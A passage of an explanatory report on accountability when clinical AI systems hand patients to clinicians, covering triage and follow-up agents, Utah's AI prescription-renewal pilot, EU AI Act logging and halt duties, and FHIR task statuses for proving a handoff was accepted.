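# Runtime accountability for AI handoffs in clinical care: delivery, context, stopping and records

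## What must be shown when an AI system hands a patient to a clinician

A handoff in medicine is the transfer of responsibility for a patient, or for a single decision about a patient, from one party to another. Most handoffs are between people, such as when a nurse going off shift briefs the nurse coming on, or an ambulance crew briefs the emergency department. In recent years, AI systems have begun to question patients about symptoms, renew prescriptions, telephone patients after operations and scan hospital records for signs of decline. Each of these systems has a limit beyond which it must hand the case to a doctor or nurse.

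The trigger is whatever starts the transfer. It can be a fixed rule (patients who are breathless after surgery always go to a surgeon), a numerical threshold, a model's classification of a case as outside its competence, or a patient's request for a human.

Many of the newer systems are agents. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, define agentic AI as a system with persistent objectives that plans over several steps and acts on other systems through tools, under human oversight. In a hospital, one such tool is the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' records, orders and messages. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use the word more narrowly, for workflow support with limited autonomy, in which a clinician explicitly approves any high-impact decision. They also note that a conventional risk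 model produces one output for a person to review, while an agent starts a sequence of actions that can run for hours. A doctor who takes over from an agent may therefore do so partway through such a sequence.

Runtime accountability is evidence, produced while a system operates, of what it did in a particular case, who took over and whether anyone could have stopped it. A trial before launch can show that a system identifies most of the patients who need a doctor, but it can't show that a particular patient later saw one.

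### AI systems that start handoffs today

Symptom triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is the most familiar case. The NHS App in England has a triage tool that adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service, such as a pharmacy or an emergency department, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* says the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months of the announcement and all users of the app by April 2028. But RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which describes an evaluation now under way, notes that little is known about what works, for whom and in what setting, although parts of the NHS already use AI triage.

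American hospitals are moving in the same direction by telephone. Duke Cancer Institute is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. That figure measures relief for the nurses. Judging the handoff would require knowing how many of the callers who needed a nurse reached one, and how quickly.

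Prescription renewal is a narrower task. TechTarget reports that in a Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic escalated 28% of cases to a physician and recommended renewal in the other 72%, and that physicians reviewed those recommendations.

Follow-up calls are closer to ordinary clinical conversation. Dora, an automated voice system, telephones patients after cataract surgery and asks about their recovery. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, a prospective case study, reports that Dora classed 36 patients (41.4%) as having no clinical concerns one week after the operation, so they could have gone without a call from a clinician. SBRI Healthcare, a public funder of health technology for the NHS, says Dora manages up to 70% of cataract follow-ups by itself. Even at that rate, at least three in ten patients still need a person, and the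 value of the call to them depends on how well Dora hands them over.

Michigan Orthopedic Center, a practice with 11 surgeons, worked with the vendor IntelePeer on a similar system. Its voice agent asks patients about pain, wounds and medication after a procedure, then sends a summary to the EHR. Clayton Dorenkamp, the spine surgeon who led the work, insisted that the agent gather information and give no medical advice, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI meets specialty care*. The practice began with calls from patients and was still planning outgoing calls after surgery.

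Deterioration alerts involve no conversation. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, software called the Epic Deterioration Index recalculates each inpatient's risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, the software alerts a rapid response team, whose critical-care staff can assess the patient quickly. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the alerts were introduced, deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of hospital stays in which staff activated a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. These changes cannot be attributed to the alerts alone, because the hospitals also trained their clinicians and built the notification routes. For handoffs, the important cases are the more than 60%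 of high-risk stays in which staff still did not activate a team. Staff may have looked at those patients and judged a team unnecessary, but a group-wide percentage does not show whether anyone saw each alert.

Care-coordination agents handle bookings, refill requests and similar tasks. Since November 2026, Amazon Connect Health has been able to manage incoming patient calls on its own, including outside office hours, and handle several tasks in one conversation. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, quotes an Amazon director's estimate, drawn from health system customers, that up to 60% of patient calls concern routine matters. These agents have no clinical task, but they still need a handoff trigger because a caller who wants to move an appointment may mention chest pain. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a control layer for clinical coordination software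 that sends uncertain or unsafe outputs to staff and records the reviewer's decision.

### Four claims and what would prove them

Vendors tend to describe handoffs in a single confident sentence. When IntelePeer (2026) announced the agent built with the Michigan practice, it said that the agent's screening for red-flag symptoms immediately escalates urgent cases to care teams "with full clinical context". That may well be true, but a hospital buying such a system, or an investigator looking into a death, needs to examine the assertions in that sentence separately because they call for different evidence. Vendors usually leave two further assertions unstated: that someone could have stopped the system, and that an outsider could check the whole account.

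**The right clinician received the case.** Proof of this claim is a timed record that a particular clinician, not just a "care team", accepted the case, and that this clinician was on duty and competent to deal with the problem. Acceptance is a named clinician's recorded statement that they now hold responsibility for the case. Acknowledgement is a sign only that a person has seen the handoff message. A "sent" status is not proof either, since it describes only the sender's side of the exchange. PerfectServe (2026), which sells a product that competes with answering services and so has an interest in stressing this gap, claims that most of these services cannot tell a practice whether the on-call clinician was actually paged.

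A log can correctly record that a case was "escalated" even though no person knew of it, because one software component can escalate to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a glucose-management system in which a safety component checks each recommendation. If its confidence falls below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it sends a structured warning to a caregiver component, which is also software. That component may act on the original recommendation, choose a more cautious alternative or escalate to a human clinician.

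The handoff ends at closure, the recorded event that completes it, such as a clinician assessing the patient. Acceptance alone does not end it, because a doctor can accept a case and then be called to another emergency.

**The needed context came with the case.** The handoff package is the information about the patient, and about the AI system's own actions, sent with the handoff. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* starts its minimal package with the original task verbatim, a summary of what the system has done, tried and failed to do, and the reason for escalating, with the evidence behind it. For a clinician, the provenance of a piece of information (its recorded source, time and author) matters as much as its content. With it, the clinician can tell "the patient said this at 18:52" from "a model inferred this from last month's notes".

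Proof would be a copy of the package exactly as the clinician had it when deciding, with the facts that mattered for this patient present and traceable to their sources. The usual substitute is a full transcript that nobody read. It satisfies a checklist because it contains everything, but a surgeon with three minutes to spare will not find the one sentence about breathlessness on its fourth page. A short summary instead risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. If the summary describes the pain as muscular, a busy reader may not look for another cause.

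**The system could be stopped.** A halt can stop an AI system's activity for one action, one patient, one workflow or the whole service. A nurse worried about one patient should not have to shut down follow-up calls for a thousand others. Stopping the system may not stop actions in flight, which it has started or scheduled but which have not yet taken effect, such as a text message queued for the evening or a refill request on its way to a pharmacy. A halt should therefore leave both the system and the patient's care in a defined safe state, in which somebody knows that the automated calls have stopped and has taken over the work they did.

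A record of a halt on the running system, in a drill or in real use, is better evidence that the system can be stopped than a stop button nobody has tried. The record should show that the queued actions did not take effect and that a person took over the patient's care. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a design for controls around medical AI, calls for controls that people can interrupt as well as audit. Each safeguard in the design must have a defined trigger, a response, an entry in the audit record and an owner, which is the item most easily left blank.

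**An outsider can check all this from the records.** An audit log is a time-ordered record of events in a system, kept for later review. In the design just described, the log covers the user's identity, the versions of the software and rules in force, the outputs, the clinician's actions and the time of each event. That list works well for one system, but a handoff involves at least two. An opinion article in Observer describes a hypothetical case in which a patient gets the wrong medication after one agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a third dispenses it. Each company can at best produce a log of its own actions, and none has a record of what passed between them. The article cites no survey of how common this is, but the problem follows from each organisation logging only what its own software does. A shared format helps to join the logs, and FHIR, the common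 standard for exchanging health data between systems, defines record types for tasks, messages and audit events.

Proof means that a reviewer with no stake in the outcome can reconstruct the sequence of events from both the sender's and the receiver's records, and can tell whether anyone has altered them. Even a detailed log fails this standard if its owner can edit it without leaving a trace. The remedy is to make records tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented.

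The other three claims depend on this last one. If a vendor can rewrite the log after an incident, then the time of acceptance, the contents of the package and the success of the halt all rest on the vendor's word. None of the four claims establishes that the AI system was right to start the handoff, or that it started one whenever it should have. If an AI system making a follow-up call misses a dangerous symptom, the log will show an uneventful call. The claims also don't settle who is legally at fault, because that depends on duties that don't come from the log.

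### An invented case

The following case is invented. An automated follow-up system phones a patient on a Friday evening, five days after knee surgery, to ask how recovery is going. The patient reports calf pain and breathlessness. After leg surgery, calf pain can mean a clot in a deep vein, and breathlessness can mean that part of the clot has travelled to the lungs, where it can kill.

For this combination of symptoms, the follow-up system requires a surgeon to accept the case within 15 minutes. If nobody does, a backup route starts.

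| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:52 | The patient reports calf pain and breathlessness. The system sends a handoff message to Dr A. |
| 19:00 | Dr A's shift ends. Dr A has not opened the message. |
| 19:05 | A scheduled text message tells the patient to keep exercising. |
| 19:07 | The 15-minute deadline passes with no acceptance, and the backup route starts. |
| 19:11 | Dr B accepts the case. |
| 19:14 | Dr B calls the patient. |

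The patient has a clot in the lung.

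## What licensing, malpractice law and governance leave unproved

Suppose that in the invented case Dr A and Dr B both hold licences, the hospital and the vendor both carry insurance, and a hospital committee approved the follow-up system before its first call. An investigator who knew all this would still not know whether Dr B really accepted the case at 19:11, what the handoff package contained, or why the text message about exercise went out at 19:05.

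Licensing, liability and governance are the usual answers to the question of who is accountable for medical AI. Licensing determines who may practise, liability determines who pays after harm, and governance determines who agreed to the system's use. All three depend on evidence about particular cases, but they mostly leave others to produce it.

### Licensing

A medical licence certifies that a doctor has the training to practise. A board grants it before the doctor treats anyone and can revoke it after a complaint. Of the four claims, licensing is most relevant to the first, that the right clinician received the case, because it shows that Dr B is qualified. It can't show that Dr B was on duty that Friday or took the case, and it has no bearing on the package, the halt or the log.

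Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, notes that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah, by letting software renew prescriptions, had in effect given a medical licence to something nonhuman. Bressman and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want the software to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who spend years in training and testing. An examination for software would be useful but, like a trial before launch, would provide little evidence about one patient's handoff months later.

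The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has taken no position on Utah's AI prescription-renewal programme and regards the matter as outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

Licensing also assumes that the clinician named on a decision made it. A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. An investigator who found that name in a pharmacy's records could not infer that the clinician had seen the case.

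### Malpractice and product liability

Malpractice law applies after a patient has been harmed. In the US, a claimant generally has to prove that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that the clinician's conduct fell below the accepted standard, and that this failure caused an injury for which a court can award damages. In a product liability claim, the claimant must instead show that the product had a defect, for instance in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm.

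Causation would be the hardest thing to prove in the knee patient's case. The clot had probably formed before the phone call, so a claimant would have to show that the 22 minutes between the report of symptoms and Dr B's call made the outcome worse, or that the text message did so by encouraging exercise. The claimant would need the times of acceptance and contact, and proof that the message was sent. A court can order the parties to hand over only records that exist, and runtime accountability creates records of these facts.

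Malpractice cases also cover a skewed sample of failures. If the patient had recovered fully, there would probably have been no lawsuit, even though the failure, Dr A's unopened message, would have been the same. And many claims end in private settlements, from which other hospitals learn nothing.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts have not worked out liability for AI errors, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's prescription renewals, has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its terms of service disclaim liability for harms caused by its products, Mello notes in Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

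Jaiswal and colleagues made a related point in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). When a physician renews the wrong medicine, the patient can turn to a named clinician, a licensing board and an insurer. With automated renewal, the developer shares responsibility with a physician under contract who checked previous requests, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. Those terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration instead of a court case. An arbitrator would need to know what each of the five parties did, and when, to divide responsibility among them.

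### Hospital governance

Governance covers approving a system, setting policies for its use and reviewing it by committee. This work happens before launch and then at intervals, usually using figures aggregated across many patients.

The main American guidance, issued in September 2025, comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. It is voluntary and recommends that health organisations have AI policies and governance structures, privacy and transparency for patients, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Quality monitoring comes closest to runtime evidence, because it would make a hospital more likely to notice, for example, that urgent cases often wait too long on Friday evenings.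 Blinded reporting removes identifying details so that hospitals can share incidents with less fear, but without those details nobody can use the reports to trace one patient's handoff.

A governance committee could refuse approval until the vendor shows in a drill that the system records a named surgeon's acceptance of a handoff and that halting the system cancels queued messages. Approving a policy that "urgent cases escalate to the care team" does not show that anyone followed it in a particular case.

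### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific, since it regulates both what a system must record and how people can interrupt it. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, when device law requires an outside body to assess it. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk. Software that only reschedules appointments would probably not count as high-risk.

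Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. The Article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a result. It sets no such minimum for clinical AI, so a manufacturer could log every output of a triage system without recording the name of the nurse who took over.

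Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These duties are the strongest legal backing for the third claim, that someone could have stopped the system. However, the safe state in Article 14 refers only to the system, and the text does not require anyone to take over the patient's calls after the halt.

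Both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for a malpractice claim, which can begin years after the event.

Providers must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if someone has died. For AI that is a medical device, the Act limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the reporting rules in device law. Either way, the provider first has to learn of the incident, and it may never learn of a handoff that failed silently.

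As passed, the Act applied these duties to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. On either timetable, the duties do not bind medical devices in December 2026, so a hospital that wants such logs from a device today has to write them into its purchase contract. Whether the duties already bind emergency triage systems depends on the postponement, so a buyer should check the amended text.

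### What Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires

Utah let an AI system make clinical decisions, and the terms are available to read, which is rare. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend enforcement of particular rules for a limited trial. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The resulting contract is the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, it has signatures from October 2025. It incorporates Doctronic's proposal, which contains most of the promises about handoffs.

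Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the request.

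The system must escalate a case to a provider licensed in Utah if Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. It must also escalate when a case falls outside its guidelines or passes a preset complexity threshold, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The contract does not give the thresholds.

Patients get no clinical handoff if the AI cannot identify them, match the name on the label or read the prescription. The AI tells them that it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support. That is reasonable for a blurred photograph, but a patient with two blood-pressure tablets left has the same clinical need whether or not the photograph is legible, and the contract does not make anyone responsible for noticing that need.

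Patients can ask for a physician's review at any point, and the interface must present that option clearly. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can escalate any renewal to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah, through a direct channel to the company's physicians' group. These safeguards are valuable because they don't depend on the AI detecting its own mistake. However, the contract does not say which member of the group must answer a pharmacist's request.

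Doctronic promises to log "every decision point in the AI system" and make the log available for review. Taken literally, this covers the software's reasoning up to the moment of escalation, but not when the physician opened the case, what was on their screen or what they did next. The contract also sets no retention period for the log and does not require it to be tamper-evident. A cybersecurity clause calls for mechanisms that check the integrity of information, which could support a tamper-evidence requirement, but it does not mention the log. A privacy clause limits the storage of patient data to what continuity of care and quality assurance require, though an investigator might want the data for longer.

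Each month Doctronic must report how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. It also includes its physicians' observations and a random sample of redacted excerpts. It must report complaints and any harm from a renewal that it learns of. The reports don't have to include how many escalated patients reached a physician or how long they waited.

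For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review each decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter. Press accounts describe thresholds for each type of medicine instead. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and Nonalgorithmic applies both the 250 and 1,000 thresholds to requests within each group of medicines. The contract's drug list uses at least nine class labels, so the per-class rule would require at least 2,250 reviews in advance. The office's director can amend the proposal in writing, which may explain the discrepancy.

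During the phase when a physician reviews everything, a failed escalation is likely to be noticed. Once review moves to after the fact, escalation is the main way for a doubtful request to reach a doctor before the patient takes the drug.

Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement by email at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Termination removes the company's legal protection. The agreement doesn't specify what then happens to requests in progress, renewals already on their way to a pharmacy, or patients waiting for a physician.

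Under one waiver, the Division agrees not to act against a provider who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This confirms that the name on a renewal doesn't prove a doctor was involved. A second waiver exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that a provider must create and keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Privacy law still applies, and injured patients keep their legal remedies, but a patient who wants to know why the AI renewed a drug cannot use that rule to get the record.

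A builder who used this agreement as a template would need to add four items:

| Needed for a handoff | In the Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|
| Acceptance deadline | None. Urgent cases are to get immediate attention from a physician, with no limit in minutes and no backup route. |
| Named recipient | None. Cases go to a licensed physician or provider, or to the company's physicians' group. |
| Package contents | None. The proposal lists what the AI must ask the patient, but not what the physician must receive. |
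| Operational stop | None. The parties can end the contract, but no clause describes how to halt the running service or its actions in flight. |

The measure that comes closest to timing the handoff is planned for the last phase. It is the average time from a patient's request to the prescription's arrival at the pharmacy. An escalated request that no physician opened would have no arrival time, so the average would exclude it.

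Doctronic's software may well have some of these features. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the chatbot transferring a patient to a doctor when a request needs more attention. But the contract gives the state no right to require a deadline or a named recipient, and it sets no agreed standard for judging a slow transfer.

### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the programme immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may find a new side effect or interaction. They also argued that patients who refill without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

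The refusal came a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The heads of the AI office and the licensing division replied that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of the safeguards those reviewers had suggested. They argued mainly that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that the AI office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and invited the board to examine figures on agreement and escalation.

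The reply answers the board's fear of unsupervised refills in April 2026 well, but it is weaker on the later phases, when that physician is no longer involved beforehand. At a board meeting in March, the chair, Alan Smith, had already feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the same meeting that individual physicians could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. Software may therefore renew a prescription that a doctor wrote, and the contract does not require anyone to tell the doctor.

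Other physicians' groups backed the board's concern. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The programme's own oversight was also in question, since Perrone reported in July that its five-member board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

In support of the pilot, Doctronic's proposal points out that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. It is therefore fair to compare the pilot with ordinary refills, many of which also leave little evidence of careful thought. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made this comparison when it considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing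 EHR. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that clinicians across the US routinely have when they renew a drug.

That comparison has a limit when it comes to escalation. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. If an abnormal result is in a record the AI can't read and the patient doesn't mention it, nothing will trigger escalation, and the log will show a routine renewal.

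### What the pilot's figures measure

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers, whom the office does not name, found weaknesses that could be exploited by deliberately misleading the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

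The first substantial results covered five months, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 100 cases, that is six or seven renewals that a physician disagreed with and nearly nine escalations that a physician did not think appropriate. Unnecessary escalations waste time, but the disputed renewals matter more for safety because in the last phase most of them would go out without a physician reviewing them.

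Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 97% agreement when a second reviewer's opinion is also counted. It cautions that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Even perfect agreement would be evidence about the AI's judgement and could not show whether an escalated patient reached a doctor.

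Later figures make that gap more obvious. On 22 October 2026 the radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on these. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, reviewers flagged a little over 2% of them. Doctronic has said publicly that there were no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its results for the state.

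More than 1,700 requests therefore ended some other way. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 72%, unless that figure counted only the requests that reached a recommendation. Some patients presumably gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list. Others needed a doctor. The totals do not separate these groups, so the state can't tell how many people the AI sent to a physician, how many a physician accepted, and how many went without their medicine. One more line in the monthly report, giving the number of escalated requests and the time at which a named physician accepted each one, would supply most of this information.

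The pilot has continued past its initial 12-month agreement, which began on 24 October 2025. Utah Code's *Program extension* allows one 12-month extension. On 4 November 2026 HealthDay reported that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list, and two weeks later Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open to patients. The state has presumably granted the extension, although neither article mentions one.

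Utah has approved more pilots of a similar kind. One of them, August AI, will also renew prescriptions, and its system screens for suicide risk as well as drug interactions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state has also changed its approach to oversight. Nolla met the medical board before its approval, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This makes the review more independent of the company, but it still covers the quality of prescriptions, not the delivery of handoffs.

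### The case for licensing AI systems and clarifying liability

Someone who favours stronger licensing or liability could reply that weak incentives explain all these missing clauses. On this view, Doctronic has little reason to record acceptance times because the state has waived the rules and the terms of service shift risk to patients. If a board could revoke the AI's licence, or the company were clearly liable for a missed handoff, the company would collect the evidence without being asked. Doctors keep careful notes partly because a board or a court may ask for them. Insurers could add to the incentive by charging more when a company can't show who took over a case.

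This argument has some merit, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon test it. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A missing log could therefore be expensive, at least for a company that should have kept one.

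Utah's agreement also supports part of the argument. It works rather like a temporary licence, and it produced physician reviews, monthly figures and a promise of logging that the company might not otherwise have made public.

A company that fears a lawsuit wants records that help its defence, which are not always the ones a patient needs. It can use a detailed log of the AI's questions to show diligence, but a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody compile a list of escalated cases that waited four hours, because the list would be evidence of negligence. Liability is also a weak incentive when few patients sue, and a patient whose escalation went unanswered may never learn that there was one.

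So the incentive probably needs a specification too. A licence or an insurance policy could require a named recipient, a deadline and a tested halt, just as the Utah agreement requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests. Utah could request acceptance times for every escalated case without a new law, because its agreement already lets the AI office ask for any other relevant information in the monthly reports. Doctronic might not have those times, since the contract never required the company to record them.

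## Getting the handoff to the right clinician and proving it arrived

The system will record acceptance times only if somebody requires it to before it takes its first call. A hospital can set that requirement in a handoff specification, a short document with five entries for each kind of urgent case. For the knee patient, it might read as follows.

| Entry | Follow-up calls after knee surgery |
|---|---|
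| Trigger | The patient reports both calf pain and breathlessness. |
| Recipient role | The orthopaedic surgeon on call. |
| Acceptance deadline | 15 minutes after the patient's report. |
| Backup route | The hospital switchboard telephones the on-call surgeon, using its own rota. After ten more minutes it telephones a senior surgeon. |
| Closing event | A clinician has examined the patient in person and recorded the result. |

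The trigger has to be specific enough for an engineer to test. "Urgent symptoms" would leave the definition of "urgent" up to the software or whoever configures it. The document identifies the recipient by role so that it works every evening, whoever is on duty.

The deadline runs from the patient's report, because a deadline that ran from delivery of the message would never start if the message didn't arrive. The handoff stays open until a clinician examines the patient, since nobody can rule out a clot in the lung by telephone. Dr B's call at 19:14 therefore doesn't close it.

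A hospital should also decide in advance what the system tells the patient in the meantime. For symptoms like these, many clinicians would want it to advise calling an ambulance at once, whether or not the message reaches a clinician.

### What each message state proves

A handoff can pass through six states between the trigger and the closing event. The last column of the table gives the nearest status of a FHIR Task, which is a record of work that one party asks another to do.

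| State | What it proves | What it leaves open | FHIR Task status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The AI system released the message. | Whether the address was valid. | requested |
| Delivered | The message reached a device or inbox. | Whether anyone is looking at it. | requested |
| Opened | Someone displayed the message. | Who did so, and whether they took it in. | requested |
| Acknowledged | A person has seen the message. | Whether that person will act. | requested, or received if the person has also claimed the task |
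| Accepted | A named clinician has taken responsibility. | Whether they gave the case any thought, and what they did next. | accepted, then in-progress |
| Closed | The closing event took place. | Whether the care was good. | completed |

The "received" status is the most likely to cause trouble. *Task Status*, from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, reserves it for a task that somebody has claimed but not yet agreed to do. An engineer who goes by the everyday meaning will set it when the message reaches a phone, and the record will then show a case as claimed when nobody has seen it. HL7 Australia's *AU eRequesting Implementation Guide*, written for diagnostic tests, lets a task go directly from requested to accepted. A Swiss guide, fhir.ch's *CH UMZH Connect IG (R4)*, omits "received". Omitting it is probably safer for an urgent handoff.

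Delivery and opening have no main status of their own, but builders can record them in the business status, a separate field for finer detail. In the blood-test example in HL7's *workflow communications*, the main status is "in progress" while the business status is "specimen available". A knee-surgery handoff could likewise have the main status "requested" and the business status "delivered, unopened".

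The Swiss guide also lets only the receiving side change the main status, so an AI system can't mark its own handoff as accepted. This rule is worth copying too. However, the guide allows a task's owner to be an organisation, so a builder who needs a named clinician has to require one explicitly. The "ready" status needs similar care, because HL7 intends it for work where acceptance is assumed. A vendor that used it for urgent cases would skip acceptance, the step the hospital most needs to see.

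If a surgeon rejects the case, the backup should start immediately instead of waiting for the deadline. If a surgeon accepts the case but later has to give it up, a system built on the Australian guide would have to cancel the task and issue a new one with a new deadline, because an accepted task can move only to in-progress or cancelled under that guide.

A record that a clinician opened an alert does not prove that anyone acted on it. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 alerts about critically abnormal scans and X-rays at a Veterans Affairs hospital in Houston and its clinics in 2007 and 2008. Two weeks after transmission, clinicians had not opened 18.1% of the alerts. After four weeks, 7.7% had still not led to follow-up such as another test or a call to the patient. Follow-up was missing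 for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 92 results that nobody had followed up by then, 11 led to a new diagnosis of cancer.

An unopened alert did not prove that a result had been missed either. Trainee doctors left 74 alerts unopened about results that were still dealt with, 34 by the trainee and 40 by a different clinician. Whether an alert has been opened is therefore a poor signal for when to stop the timer on a handoff, which should stop only when the handoff is accepted.

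### Turning a role into a person

A specification can name "the on-call surgeon" as the recipient, but software needs that surgeon's phone or pager number to send the message. It usually checks a rota to find who holds the role at that hour, then looks up that person's number in an on-call directory. Different departments often maintain the rota and the directory, and either can be out of date.

*Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away* (Gupta and Khanna, 2016) describes a 57-year-old woman who became short of breath after hip surgery and whose heart then stopped before staff revived her. A radiologist saw on her X-ray that air had collapsed a lung, which can be fatal within minutes, but couldn't find out which doctor to page. The radiologist had to phone the recovery unit and ask a nurse to look up the online rota. The patient recovered once the right doctor got the message.

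Physicians in Toronto found that 1,409 (14%) of the 10,190 pages staff at two hospitals sent over two months in 2008 went to the wrong doctor. Nearly half of those needed an answer within an hour. According to HealthDay's *Pages to Doctors Don't Always Hit the Mark*, the doctors paged in error were off duty and out of the hospital. In one incident, a doctor was available all day but nobody could reach them because someone had miscopied the paper rota onto a whiteboard.

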